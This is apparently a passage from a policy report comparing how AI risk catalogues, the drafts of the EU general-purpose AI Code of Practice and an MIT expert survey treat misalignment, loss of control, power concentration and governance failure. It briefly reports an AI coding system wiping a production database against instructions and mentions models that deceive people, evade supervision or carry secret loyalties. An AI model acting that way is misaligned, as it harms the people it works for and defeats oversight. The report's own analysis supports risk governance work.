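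The gap probably comes from the atlas's scope rather than from merging risks. IBM's *AI risk atlas*, the online version, is a guide to the risks of working with generative AI, foundation models and machine-learning models. It tags some risks as traditional, meaning they also apply to older kinds of model. A firm that uses AI to answer customers' questions has little reason to worry about a coup. Leaving out catastrophic risks may be a sensible way to save such a firm's attention, but the same omission would be serious for a company that trains the most capable models.

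The codes cannot completely rule out merging. Under the single-code rule, an IBM entry that touched on misalignment could have gone under governance failure because that seemed the better fit. Reading the nine entries would settle the question. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a free tool that makes this easy by letting anyone choose a subdomain and open the full record of each risk in it.

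A person would have to do the reading, though. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to map which risks governance documents cover, but the model handled governance failure too poorly for the researchers to rely on the result.

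## How government and international catalogues changed between versions

The MIT repository describes risks but doesn't require anyone to act on them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes an official list of risks, and a risk's place in that list helps determine whether an AI company has to assess it. The code went through three drafts before the final text appeared on 10 July 2025.

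In the final text, the drafters merged automated AI research (the use of AI to develop more AI) into loss of control, treated misalignment as a cause of other risks, and named power concentration only as an example for companies to consider. They did not place misalignment, loss of control or power concentration under governance failure.

### What the EU Code is for

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Roughly, this means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A company can voluntarily sign the Code to show how it meets these obligations, but following the Code does not conclusively prove that it has obeyed the law. The experts who chaired the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

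The European Commission's AI Office chose those experts, who were independent of the companies. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre analysis (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The AI Act had already linked some of the risks before the chairs began. Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph that *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reproduces, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a single concern. It lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a separate concern and does not mention power concentration. The drafters therefore inherited the link between misalignment and loss of control, but had a legal basis for treating automated AI research as a separate risk.

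### From six named risks to four

The first draft, from late 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises. The second, from 19 December 2024, listed five, and the final text lists four. The table compares the three lists and adds some risks that never had their own heading. "Named" means that the risk is on the main list.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
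|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale manipulation | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named, if illegal | Example only |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Merged into loss of human oversight | Possible cause of loss of control |
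| Misalignment | Not named | Listed as a tendency of models | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Power concentration | Not named | Absent from the risk lists | Example only |
| Loss of human agency | Not named | Mentioned among optional risks | Absent |

#### Automated AI research

Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* paraphrases the original category as the risk of unpredictable, fast-paced development when companies use models to do AI research. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) listed this risk as an example of loss of human oversight, alongside models that deceive people or evade supervision.

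They did not explain this merger directly. However, a note on the changes says they clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", and the draft describes automated AI research as a capability. This distinction is probably the reason for the merger, and it is a sensible one. A model that can do AI research could contribute to several kinds of harm, as could a model that can plan far ahead. A company that listed the capability beside the harms might count the same danger twice.

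The merger still leaves out some risks from automated research. Suppose a company hands most of its research to AI systems, keeps them under firm control, and gains a two-year lead over every competitor. Under the first draft, this would have been a reason to assess those risks. It does not fit the final definition of loss of control, because staff can still direct, modify and shut down the models. The danger is that the company might use its lead to concentrate power.

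The wording also became narrower. The second draft mentions capabilities that "could greatly accelerate AI research and development", whether people or AI systems direct the work, while the final text mentions models "autonomously creating or improving" other AI. A research team that closely supervises its AI systems would fit the earlier wording much better than the later one. The ability to automate AI research remains on a separate list of possible sources of systemic risk, so a company should still consider it when looking for risks beyond the four.

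#### Misalignment

Misalignment was never a named risk in these lists. The second draft includes it among models' "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The final version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values and lists misalignment first among the possible sources of loss of control.

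This treatment resembles the bow-tie diagram described earlier, in which misalignment is a cause and loss of control is the top event. It seems a reasonable way to sort risks. A company that assesses loss of control under the Code has to consider misalignment, and it can still record misalignment separately from other causes, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

Both the second draft and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same group, also note that measures might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks, "including instances of misalignment". The final definition of loss of control does not make that distinction, so a company has to make it when it writes scenarios for how the loss could happen.

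#### Power concentration and human agency

Power concentration, unlike automated research, became more prominent in the final text. The second draft's risk lists do not name it, though a catch-all item about democratic processes and public security may imply it. The final text includes "risks from concentration of power" among its examples. Both versions also mention "power-seeking" elsewhere, but as a tendency of models, so the term does not cover an executive who seeks power with a model's help.

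The drafters did not say why they kept power concentration off the main list, but the criteria in the second draft suggest a reason. They favoured risks that major international documents already recognised, that a model's developer could meaningfully assess, and that someone had already shown how to assess in part. A developer can measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks and check it for secret loyalties, but cannot easily judge whether a country's courts and armed forces would resist a coup. Such criteria produce a workable list, but they favour risks for which tests already exist.

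The second draft also asked companies to consider large-scale harm to human agency, in the same catch-all item, but the final list of examples leaves it out. This matters for the gradual form of loss of control, in which people could still switch off any particular model but have come to depend on AI for too much to do so. The final definition of loss of control concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", which describes the sudden form far better. A company could still include the gradual form under risks to "society as a whole", one of the Code's five broad types of risk.

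### The argument over optional risks

The second draft divided risks into two tiers. Companies had to treat "selected" risks as systemic, but only had to consider "additional" risks when looking for other systemic risks. Torchio and Goodger report that critics said this hierarchy contradicted the AI Act and made large-scale discrimination an optional risk. The criticism of the hierarchy fits the second draft, but the criticism about discrimination does not quite fit, since large-scale illegal discrimination was still among the selected risks.

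In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination to the optional tier and renamed that tier "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The drafters accepted that the risks in this tier were serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would address them better.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a response from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, disputes this law by law. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks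 to fundamental rights.

The group also explained that companies had to define an unacceptable level for each selected risk, in effect a red line, but not for optional risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified and did not have to look for any it had missed. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), added that companies could refuse to share information about unselected risks with the businesses that build on their models.

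Other critics wanted different priorities. Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing platform, objected to the risks selected in both the first and third drafts of the Code. Its comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, welcomed regular updates to the Code because they would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. Long lists of risks also have drawbacks. Torchio and Goodger, who generally favour stricter rules, acknowledge that an overly broad definition of systemic risk could burden developers of models that pose little risk.

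The objections about discrimination and privacy apply to power concentration too, perhaps more strongly. If a company leaves privacy out of its assessment, data protection law still gives people some protection. Criminal law forbids a coup, but it does not require an AI company to test its models for secret loyalties.

### What a company must do under the final text

The adopted *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways a risk can enter a company's assessment. The company must always include four "specified" risks. It must also draw up its own list of risks that the model could pose, analyse them, and decide which are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the requirements in the same way. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because, in their reading, it no longer distinguishes between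 systemic risks, but that reading is only partly right.

| Step | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Getting onto the company's first list | Automatic | The company must draw on it as an example |
| Deciding whether it is systemic | Already decided | The company decides, using criteria in the Code |
| Writing scenarios | Required | Required only if the company identifies it as systemic |
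| Testing, modelling, estimating and monitoring the risk | Required | Same condition |
| Adding safeguards if the risk is unacceptable | Required | Same condition |

The distinction therefore matters when a company is identifying which risks are systemic. Once it has identified a risk as systemic, it must follow the same main steps whether or not the risk is one of the four. The category label has a practical effect, but it doesn't determine which safeguard the company will choose, so two companies could both assess loss of control and respond quite differently.

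At the second step, a company would compare power concentration with the Code's three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. An AI-enabled coup would plausibly depend on very capable AI, since weaker systems could not replace soldiers and officials. It would also have several features that the Code lists as contributing to systemic risk, such as being hard to reverse and needing only a few people to set it off. A careful company could easily conclude that the risk qualifies, though a less careful one could argue that a coup depends more on politics than on its model.

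Companies also have reasons to keep their lists of systemic risks short. Each additional risk brings more work, and the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Power concentration raises a more specific conflict of interest, because the company's own leaders could be among those who might misuse the model, and they would help decide whether to assess that risk.

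Some checks limit this discretion. Companies must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and an independent scientific panel, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Signatories also agree to interpret the risk list in good faith when its meaning is in doubt. Torchio and Goodger add that companies must document how they searched for other risks and publish summaries of what they found.

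These checks may come too late for a coup that starts inside a company. Torchio and Goodger point out that regulators receive the full report on a model only when the company releases it. An executive could use a powerful model internally for months before then. The final text also dropped the whistleblower protections that had been a separate commitment in the second draft, although employees may be best placed to notice such a plan. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel to fill the gap. Torchio and Goodger want the protections restored in the next review of the Code, due by 2027.

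### One label with several meanings

Loss of control stayed on the main list throughout, apart from the temporary change of name, but the term may not have kept the same meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of the term and found no consensus. It focused on the EU Code and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report because large groups of experts and officials had shaped both.

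| Text | What counts as loss of control | Does it require that people have no clear way back? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | Among other things, a system breaks its instructions, pursues unintended goals or subverts a shutdown | No |

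Stix and colleagues use a real incident to show how two definitions of loss of control differ. An AI coding system wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. The incident arguably fits the EU definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, which would mean that loss of control is already happening. It does not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily.

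This reading of the EU Code may be too literal. The definition appears in a list of systemic risks, and the Code tells signatories to interpret unclear cases in light of the legal meaning of "systemic risk". A wiped database at one company would hardly have a significant impact on the whole EU market. But someone who copied the definition into a risk register without its legal context would get a much broader category than the drafters probably intended.

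The Senate bill goes furthest in merging misalignment with the loss of control it can cause. It counts a system that pursues goals "different from those intended by human designers or operators" as a loss of control. That wording is close to this report's definition of misalignment. An organisation that followed it could record a loss of control when a model merely showed an unintended goal in a test.

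The definitions also treat power concentration differently. Suppose an army buys a model that is secretly loyal to an executive at the company that made it. The definition in the International AI Safety Report excludes this case because the executive still controls the model, so it isn't outside *anyone's* control. The EU wording refers to "humans losing the ability" to direct a model, without saying which humans. The army has lost that ability, or never had it, while the executive has kept it. A company could therefore classify this scenario as a loss of control under the Code. If it did, it would have to assess the scenario whatever it decided about power concentration.

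#### Three degrees of loss of control

Instead of proposing another single definition, Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** an event that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

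A review of 130 publications found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Of those, 12 were detailed enough for the researchers to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

The researchers wanted to place each scenario on two scales, one for severity and one for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They used economic cost for both:

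score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale's highest score is 100, for a cost of $550 trillion. A cost of about $1.4 billion, which scores 62, separates a deviation from a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues took the dollar figure from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance and adjusted it for inflation. Deviations, the mildest degree, cover the incidents that already happen, but the 12 scenarios that researchers describe in detail are much worse. The least expensive would cost about $30 billion and scores 71, so none of them is a deviation.

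Using one number for both the severity and persistence scales is a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The review has two scales because severity and persistence may differ, but scales based on the same number cannot show that difference. An irreversible event that did moderate damage would look the same as a brief event with the same cost. The review also excludes human disempowerment because its cost is too uncertain to estimate, which leaves out much of what other writers mean by gradual loss of control.

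The three degrees are a useful addition to a single label, even with rough boundaries. A company can reduce the chance of another wiped database by giving its coding system fewer permissions and keeping backups, but an AI-made pandemic calls for emergency plans that involve governments. If a register lists both simply as "loss of control", managers may believe that safeguards against the first also protect against the second.

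Stix and colleagues also distinguish a loss of control from its cause. They expect it to begin with either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system fails without having the wrong goals, so solving alignment would remove only one of the two causes. The EU definition's list of possible causes starts with misalignment and consists mostly of things that a capable, determined system might do. The list is not exhaustive, but a hurried reader could take it as complete and overlook malfunctions.

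### How other catalogues divide the same risks

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 paper intended to inform the EU's list, offered an alternative arrangement. It reviewed 86 academic documents and sorted the systemic risks in them into 13 categories, with separate categories for control, power and governance.

| Risk | The 2024 taxonomy | Final EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Part of "Control" | Possible cause of loss of control |
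| Loss of control | Part of "Control" | Specified risk |
| Power concentration | "Power", a separate category | Example that companies must draw on |
| Automated AI research | No separate category | Capability and possible cause of loss of control |
| Governance failure | "Governance", a separate category | Not a named risk |

The 2024 scheme is clearer about power. Its category covers military, economic and political power, and the description concerns whoever owns or controls the AI, without the MIT repository's emphasis on inequality. The scheme is less clear about control, which it defines as AI acting against human interests "due to misalignment, loss of control, or rogue AI scenarios". This definition lists a cause and its possible result as if they were alternatives. The EU definition handles the relationship between them better.

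Both schemes keep the other risks distinct from governance failure. In the EU Code, governance appears mainly among the safeguards: companies must assign responsibility for risks, report serious incidents and keep regulators informed. This matches the view that governance failure is usually a weak safeguard. However, companies do not have to assess the failure of regulators as a risk in itself, even though a weak regulator would make each of the four named risks worse.

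The 2024 taxonomy is fairly preliminary evidence of what academics had written. The researchers based this first version on a rapid review, with more thorough coding still under way. They did not judge how plausible each risk was, and they listed the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking them. The EU drafters could not be as neutral, because they had to decide which risks would carry automatic duties.

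The International AI Safety Report imposes no such duties, but its two editions support separating causes from outcomes. The 2025 edition defines loss of control by its outcome, whatever the cause. The 2026 edition treats misalignment as only one of the factors behind that outcome. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the 2025 edition also treats privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks. The Center criticised the third draft of the EU Code for making privacy optional and omitting environmental damage. The final Code lists both as examples, with the same status as power concentration.

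China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework sorts risks by their source rather than by the kind of harm, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a paper from an AI auditing company. This should help to separate misalignment from a planned coup, but it makes outcomes harder to follow, because a loss of control can have several sources and so could appear in several places.

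These differences make it risky to match categories by name. Galdon Clavell and colleagues record how closely each of their categories corresponds to one in another document. Their category for leaks of personal data is an exact match for one in the MIT repository, a close match for the data privacy area in NIST's July 2024 Generative AI Profile, and a narrow match for an article of the EU AI Act. The same method would show that the EU's "loss of control" is not interchangeable with the bill's.

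The company's taxonomy also handles changes over time well. When the company broadened and renamed its category for leaks of personal data, it kept the old identifier as a link to the new one, and past audits remained tied to the version they had used. The EU Code similarly requires companies to keep a changelog, with a version number and date, that records how and why they changed their safety frameworks.

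The changelog goes to the AI Office along with the framework. The Code's own list of risks has no changelog, so anyone who wants to know what happened to automated AI research in that list has to compare the drafts line by line.

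## What experts say when the risks are rated separately

The codes in the MIT repository record how writers present each risk, not how dangerous specialists think it is. In June 2026, MIT researchers published a survey that asked experts, for each of the repository's 24 headings, how much harm the risk could do and how far mitigations would reduce it. The experts rated misalignment, power concentration and governance failure separately.

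### How the survey worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios defined in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new mitigations for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address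 the risks.

MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, defines catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. It told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so an event that killed nobody could still count as catastrophic.

### How much experts expect mitigations to help

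The table compares the three risks with two others that experts rated as severe. The percentages are averages of what experts believed.

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 80 | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
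| Governance failure | 155 | About 14% | 5–10% | 29–64% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 17% | 7% | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% | 44% |

The figures for governance failure are partly inferred. Saeri and colleagues put competitive dynamics and governance failure at 14–17% under business as usual. Competitive dynamics is at 17%, which implies 14% for governance failure. With mitigations, governance failure would be between 5% and 10%, because it is not among the five risks that stay above 10% and no risk falls below 5%.

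Of the three risks, only power centralization stays above 10%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Another wrote that pragmatic mitigations target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust action is slow. Experts gave more optimistic estimates for misalignment. One thought that methods for detecting and containing scheming models might prevent a catastrophe, but expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress and rules that force companies to adopt basic internal security.

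The difference between misalignment and power centralization is small, though. The 95% interval for power centralization under business as usual runs from 12% to 25%, so the survey can't establish which of the two risks experts consider more dangerous. Saeri and colleagues found that mitigations significantly lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks. The average severity of each risk fell by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, but they report no test of whether some risks fell more than others.

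Competitive dynamics offers a clearer contrast with power centralization. It starts slightly lower but falls to 7%, while power centralization falls only to 11%. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher ratings had more room to fall, which may help explain the large drop for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't explain why power centralization fell less than competitive dynamics, because power centralization started higher.

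A more serious problem is that different experts rated different risks. The 80 people who claimed knowledge of power centralization may be more pessimistic about mitigations than the people who rated competitive dynamics. The data are public, so someone could check this by comparing only the answers of experts who rated both.

The mitigation scenario was also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which mitigations would work, so a manager could learn from the survey that experts expect power centralization to be hard to reduce, but not which safeguard to choose.

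### What a merged label would hide

If someone averaged power centralization, misalignment and governance failure into one category, its chance of catastrophe would fall from about 16% to between 8% and 10% with pragmatic mitigations. A reader might well conclude that these mitigations bring the whole category below 10%, without learning that one of the three risks stays above that level.

MIT's *Delphi findings*, a set of interactive charts, already does something similar with an option to show only averages for the seven broad domains. One domain combines power centralization and governance failure with four other socioeconomic and environmental risks. With mitigations, its simple average would be between 8.5% and about 10%, although three of its six risks are above 10% and competitive dynamics is at 7%. Nothing is permanently lost in this merger because readers can switch back to the separate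 ratings.

Averaging is only one way to merge risks. An expert who saw a single category might instead estimate the chance that *any* of the three risks causes a catastrophe. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances for the separate risks, a consistent answer has to satisfy:

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) ≤ *P*(any) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃

Under business as usual, this gives a range of 18% to 49%. With mitigations, it gives a lower limit of 11% and an upper limit of 25–30%. The ranges are wide because one catastrophe could involve all three risks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely the risks were to occur together. They also did not show anyone a merged category, but the grouping experiments described earlier suggest that experts' answers would depend partly on whether the question named the three risks.

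Separate labels can also hide information. In another question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities received 21.6%, and misalignment was outside the top five. Because everyone saw the same list, differences in expertise between groups of raters cannot explain this ranking.

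However, separating weapons from dangerous capabilities may have affected this result. Saeri and colleagues distinguish people who use AI as a weapon from capabilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two overlap and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so experts worried about that scenario could have chosen either. If the two had been one category, and merging them changed nobody's concerns, between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts would have chosen it. The lower figure assumes that everyone who chose dangerous capabilities also chose weapons, and the higher figure assumes that nobody chose both.

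### Who experts hold responsible

Peter Slattery, one of the survey's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". Experts therefore rated from 1 to 5 how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each risk.

Experts' answers about who is responsible differ little from risk to risk. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did for most of them. Merging misalignment, power centralization and governance failure would probably lose little information about which actors experts hold most responsible.

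Merging the risks could obscure what actors should do about each one. Saeri and colleagues argue that for misalignment, action by the companies or people who use a model would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harms, which suggests working on the model itself. They think power centralization comes from market structure and the distribution of wealth, so it calls for competition policy, labour protections and other governance arrangements rather than work by a developer's safety team. On governance failure, one expert argued that AI companies deserve far more of the blame if they lobby against regulation.

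The responsibility ratings probably also hide differences, because a single score combined three questions: who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and whose behaviour contributes to the harm. If a company's chief executive is building secret loyalties into its models, the company contributes heavily to the danger and has the skills to remove it, but nobody should rely on it to do so. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these questions.

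The "governance actor" category has a similar weakness. A government might prevent a seizure of power or carry one out, while a standards body could do neither by itself. A high score for the whole group doesn't show which institution should watch the others.

### What experts had in mind

Even when the risks were rated separately, some experts explained one risk by pointing to another. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, saying it directly causes other harms, especially racing between developers and unsafe deployment. Another explained the danger of governance failure by describing companies that rush to build AI powerful enough to cause loss of control or human extinction.

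In terms of the bow-tie diagram, these experts rated a missing barrier by the harm that could get past it. That is a reasonable way to judge governance failure, but it means the 14% partly counts the same catastrophes as the ratings for other risks. The scenarios add to the difficulty, because "governance failure with pragmatic mitigations" is close to a contradiction. If governments make effective efforts to address AI risks, governance has already failed less.

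The ratings for power centralization have a different problem. They may have little to do with coups, since the heading also covers unequal benefits. In the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers reproduce five comments on this risk, chosen partly because they reflect patterns across several experts. The comments concern:

- companies that gather data and sell it to governments for surveillance
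- the growing share of the stock market held by a few AI companies
- the gap in AI resources between the global north and south
- AI wealth that drives up the price of property and other assets
- large companies that squeeze out new AI laboratories

None of the five describes an executive or a general using AI to overthrow a government.

The severity scale makes the 18% even harder to interpret. It classes the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below catastrophic. Only global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" reaches the top level, so an expert could reasonably have left out a coup in one country. Yet a financial loss of more than $100 billion also counts as catastrophic. One expert, commenting on unemployment, calculated that the loss would be $100 billion if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out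 of work for a year, even in a future that went well for most people.

Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as more than 100 million deaths, though it shares a severity level with one million deaths. An expert who feared a permanent dictatorship could therefore have given the same rating as one who feared a very expensive monopoly. The fall from 18% to 11% doesn't show whether experts expect mitigations to work against either danger in particular.

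Misalignment also covered a wide range of harms. One expert described a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database, which might cost a small firm thousands of dollars, but also imagined an AI system that accidentally creates a deadly virus while running laboratory experiments. Other experts doubted that AI systems have goals at all.

The repository has no separate rating for loss of control because it splits the risk between misalignment and "loss of human agency and autonomy". Experts discussed the gradual form of loss of control under the second category. One feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency, with mitigations, between 5% and 10%. Adding this to the 9% for misalignment would not give a total for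 loss of control, because the two categories overlap and each includes other harms.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their groupings "may have masked important distinctions within each category". Their example is the weapons category, which includes both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. They kept the categories broad because experts already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability and responsibility of many actors. This trade-off is sensible, but they describe the categories inconsistently. In the supplement, they say they chose the scheme because its compilers designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but in the main text they say the compilers did not treat them that way.

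### Other surveys

Few earlier ratings can be compared with these. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier surveys mostly assessed the danger from AI as a whole, and that few systematically compared different AI risks. No published survey appears to have had experts rate the same catastrophic risks both separately and in merged categories.

Forecasting tournaments gave much lower estimates, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The gap should not be attributed to grouping, because the studies differed in their definitions and participants. One of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, compared with one million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi survey. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more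 worried than their colleagues. These differences make the absolute percentages less reliable than the comparisons between risks, although even those comparisons depend on who rated each risk and how they interpreted its heading.

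## Which risks laws and lists of safeguards cover

Experts ranked power centralization as their second-greatest concern, but it is one of the five risks that a large, mostly American collection of AI laws and policies covers least. Researchers at MIT and CSET used a language model to sort those documents under the same 24 headings that the experts rated. Governance failure came out among the most covered risks, partly because the model misapplied the label.

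### How a language model scored the documents

The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET announced an April 2026 update that covers over 1,000.

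The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 subdomains. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without describing specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The pilot used a five-point scale. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the April report, the researchers switched to three points because the shorter scale was more reliable, and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

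| | Pilot | April 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security vulnerabilities and attacks; lack of transparency | Security vulnerabilities and attacks; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; privacy; lack of transparency |
| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | The same three; power centralization; environmental harm |

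Misalignment is in neither list. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, which uses the same data, reports that risks specific to the most advanced AI tend to get little coverage, or coverage at only a few stages of a system's life. The documents mention risks most often when discussing how a system is deployed and operated, but misalignment arises earlier, in training.

The method ran on a thousand documents after a small test on six. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance* page says that systematic validation is still under way and that the patterns are only indicative.

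### When governance language counts as coverage

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scoring rules, which sensibly distinguish governance from its failure. Under these rules, a law that sets up an oversight board covers governance failure only if it also describes how the board might fail or become ineffective.

The model doesn't apply this rule reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses governance-related terms, and the newsletter summary gives "risk management" as an example. The researchers therefore say that governance failure's high rank can't be relied on.

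Almost any AI law contains governance language, since creating duties and supervisors is what such laws are for. The error therefore inflates one category far more than the others. If *t* of *N* documents really discuss a risk, and the model finds all of them but also wrongly credits a share *f* of the rest, the reported count is:

*t* + *f*(*N* − *t*)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents discuss governance failure and 50 discuss power concentration. If the model mislabels 20% of the remaining documents as covering governance failure, its count is 100 + 180 = 280. If the error rate for power concentration is only 2%, its count is 50 + 19 = 69. The true ratio is two to one, but the measured ratio is about four to one, and nearly two-thirds of the documents counted under governance failure don't discuss it. These numbers are invented because the real error rates are unknown, but the direction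 of the error matches the warning.

In a risk register, a long list of committees, policies and reporting lines under "governance failure" could also be mistaken for thorough coverage, even if nobody has asked what would happen if the committees were ignored.

Grouping the results into broader categories would hide gaps in coverage. The MIT repository has seven broad domains, and one of them combines governance failure with power centralization, environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort, which are three of the five least covered risks. If a document counted as covering a domain whenever it covered any risk inside it, this domain's total would be at least as high as the total for governance failure. A reader who saw only the domain totals could easily conclude that lawmakers had dealt with power centralization.

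### Gaps in AI documents and gaps in the law

AGORA collects documents that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws that also apply to it. This particularly affects its coverage of power concentration, because competition law, for example, restrains monopolies whether or not it mentions AI. Some of the gap therefore comes from what the archive collects. The gap is more likely to be real for safeguards specific to AI, such as checks for secret loyalties.

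Hung and colleagues had the same problem when they compared 684 US federal documents with the expert survey's ratings of how vulnerable different sectors are. For each risk and sector, they converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, a sector rated 4 out of 5 for a risk gets (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. If 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the gap is 0.45.

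Experts rated finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable, but the documents gave them relatively little coverage. This doesn't show that the two sectors lack protection, because banks and hospitals also have to follow many rules that were not written for AI. Hung and colleagues add that their method produces a gap in most comparisons, because experts gave most sectors medium or high ratings and few documents discuss every sector. They recommend using the scores only to rank sectors.

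Their measure of depth is more informative than a count of mentions. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the federal documents that mention it reach the top score. Most mentions are a few sentences long and include no detailed measures, so counting them exaggerates how much the documents require.

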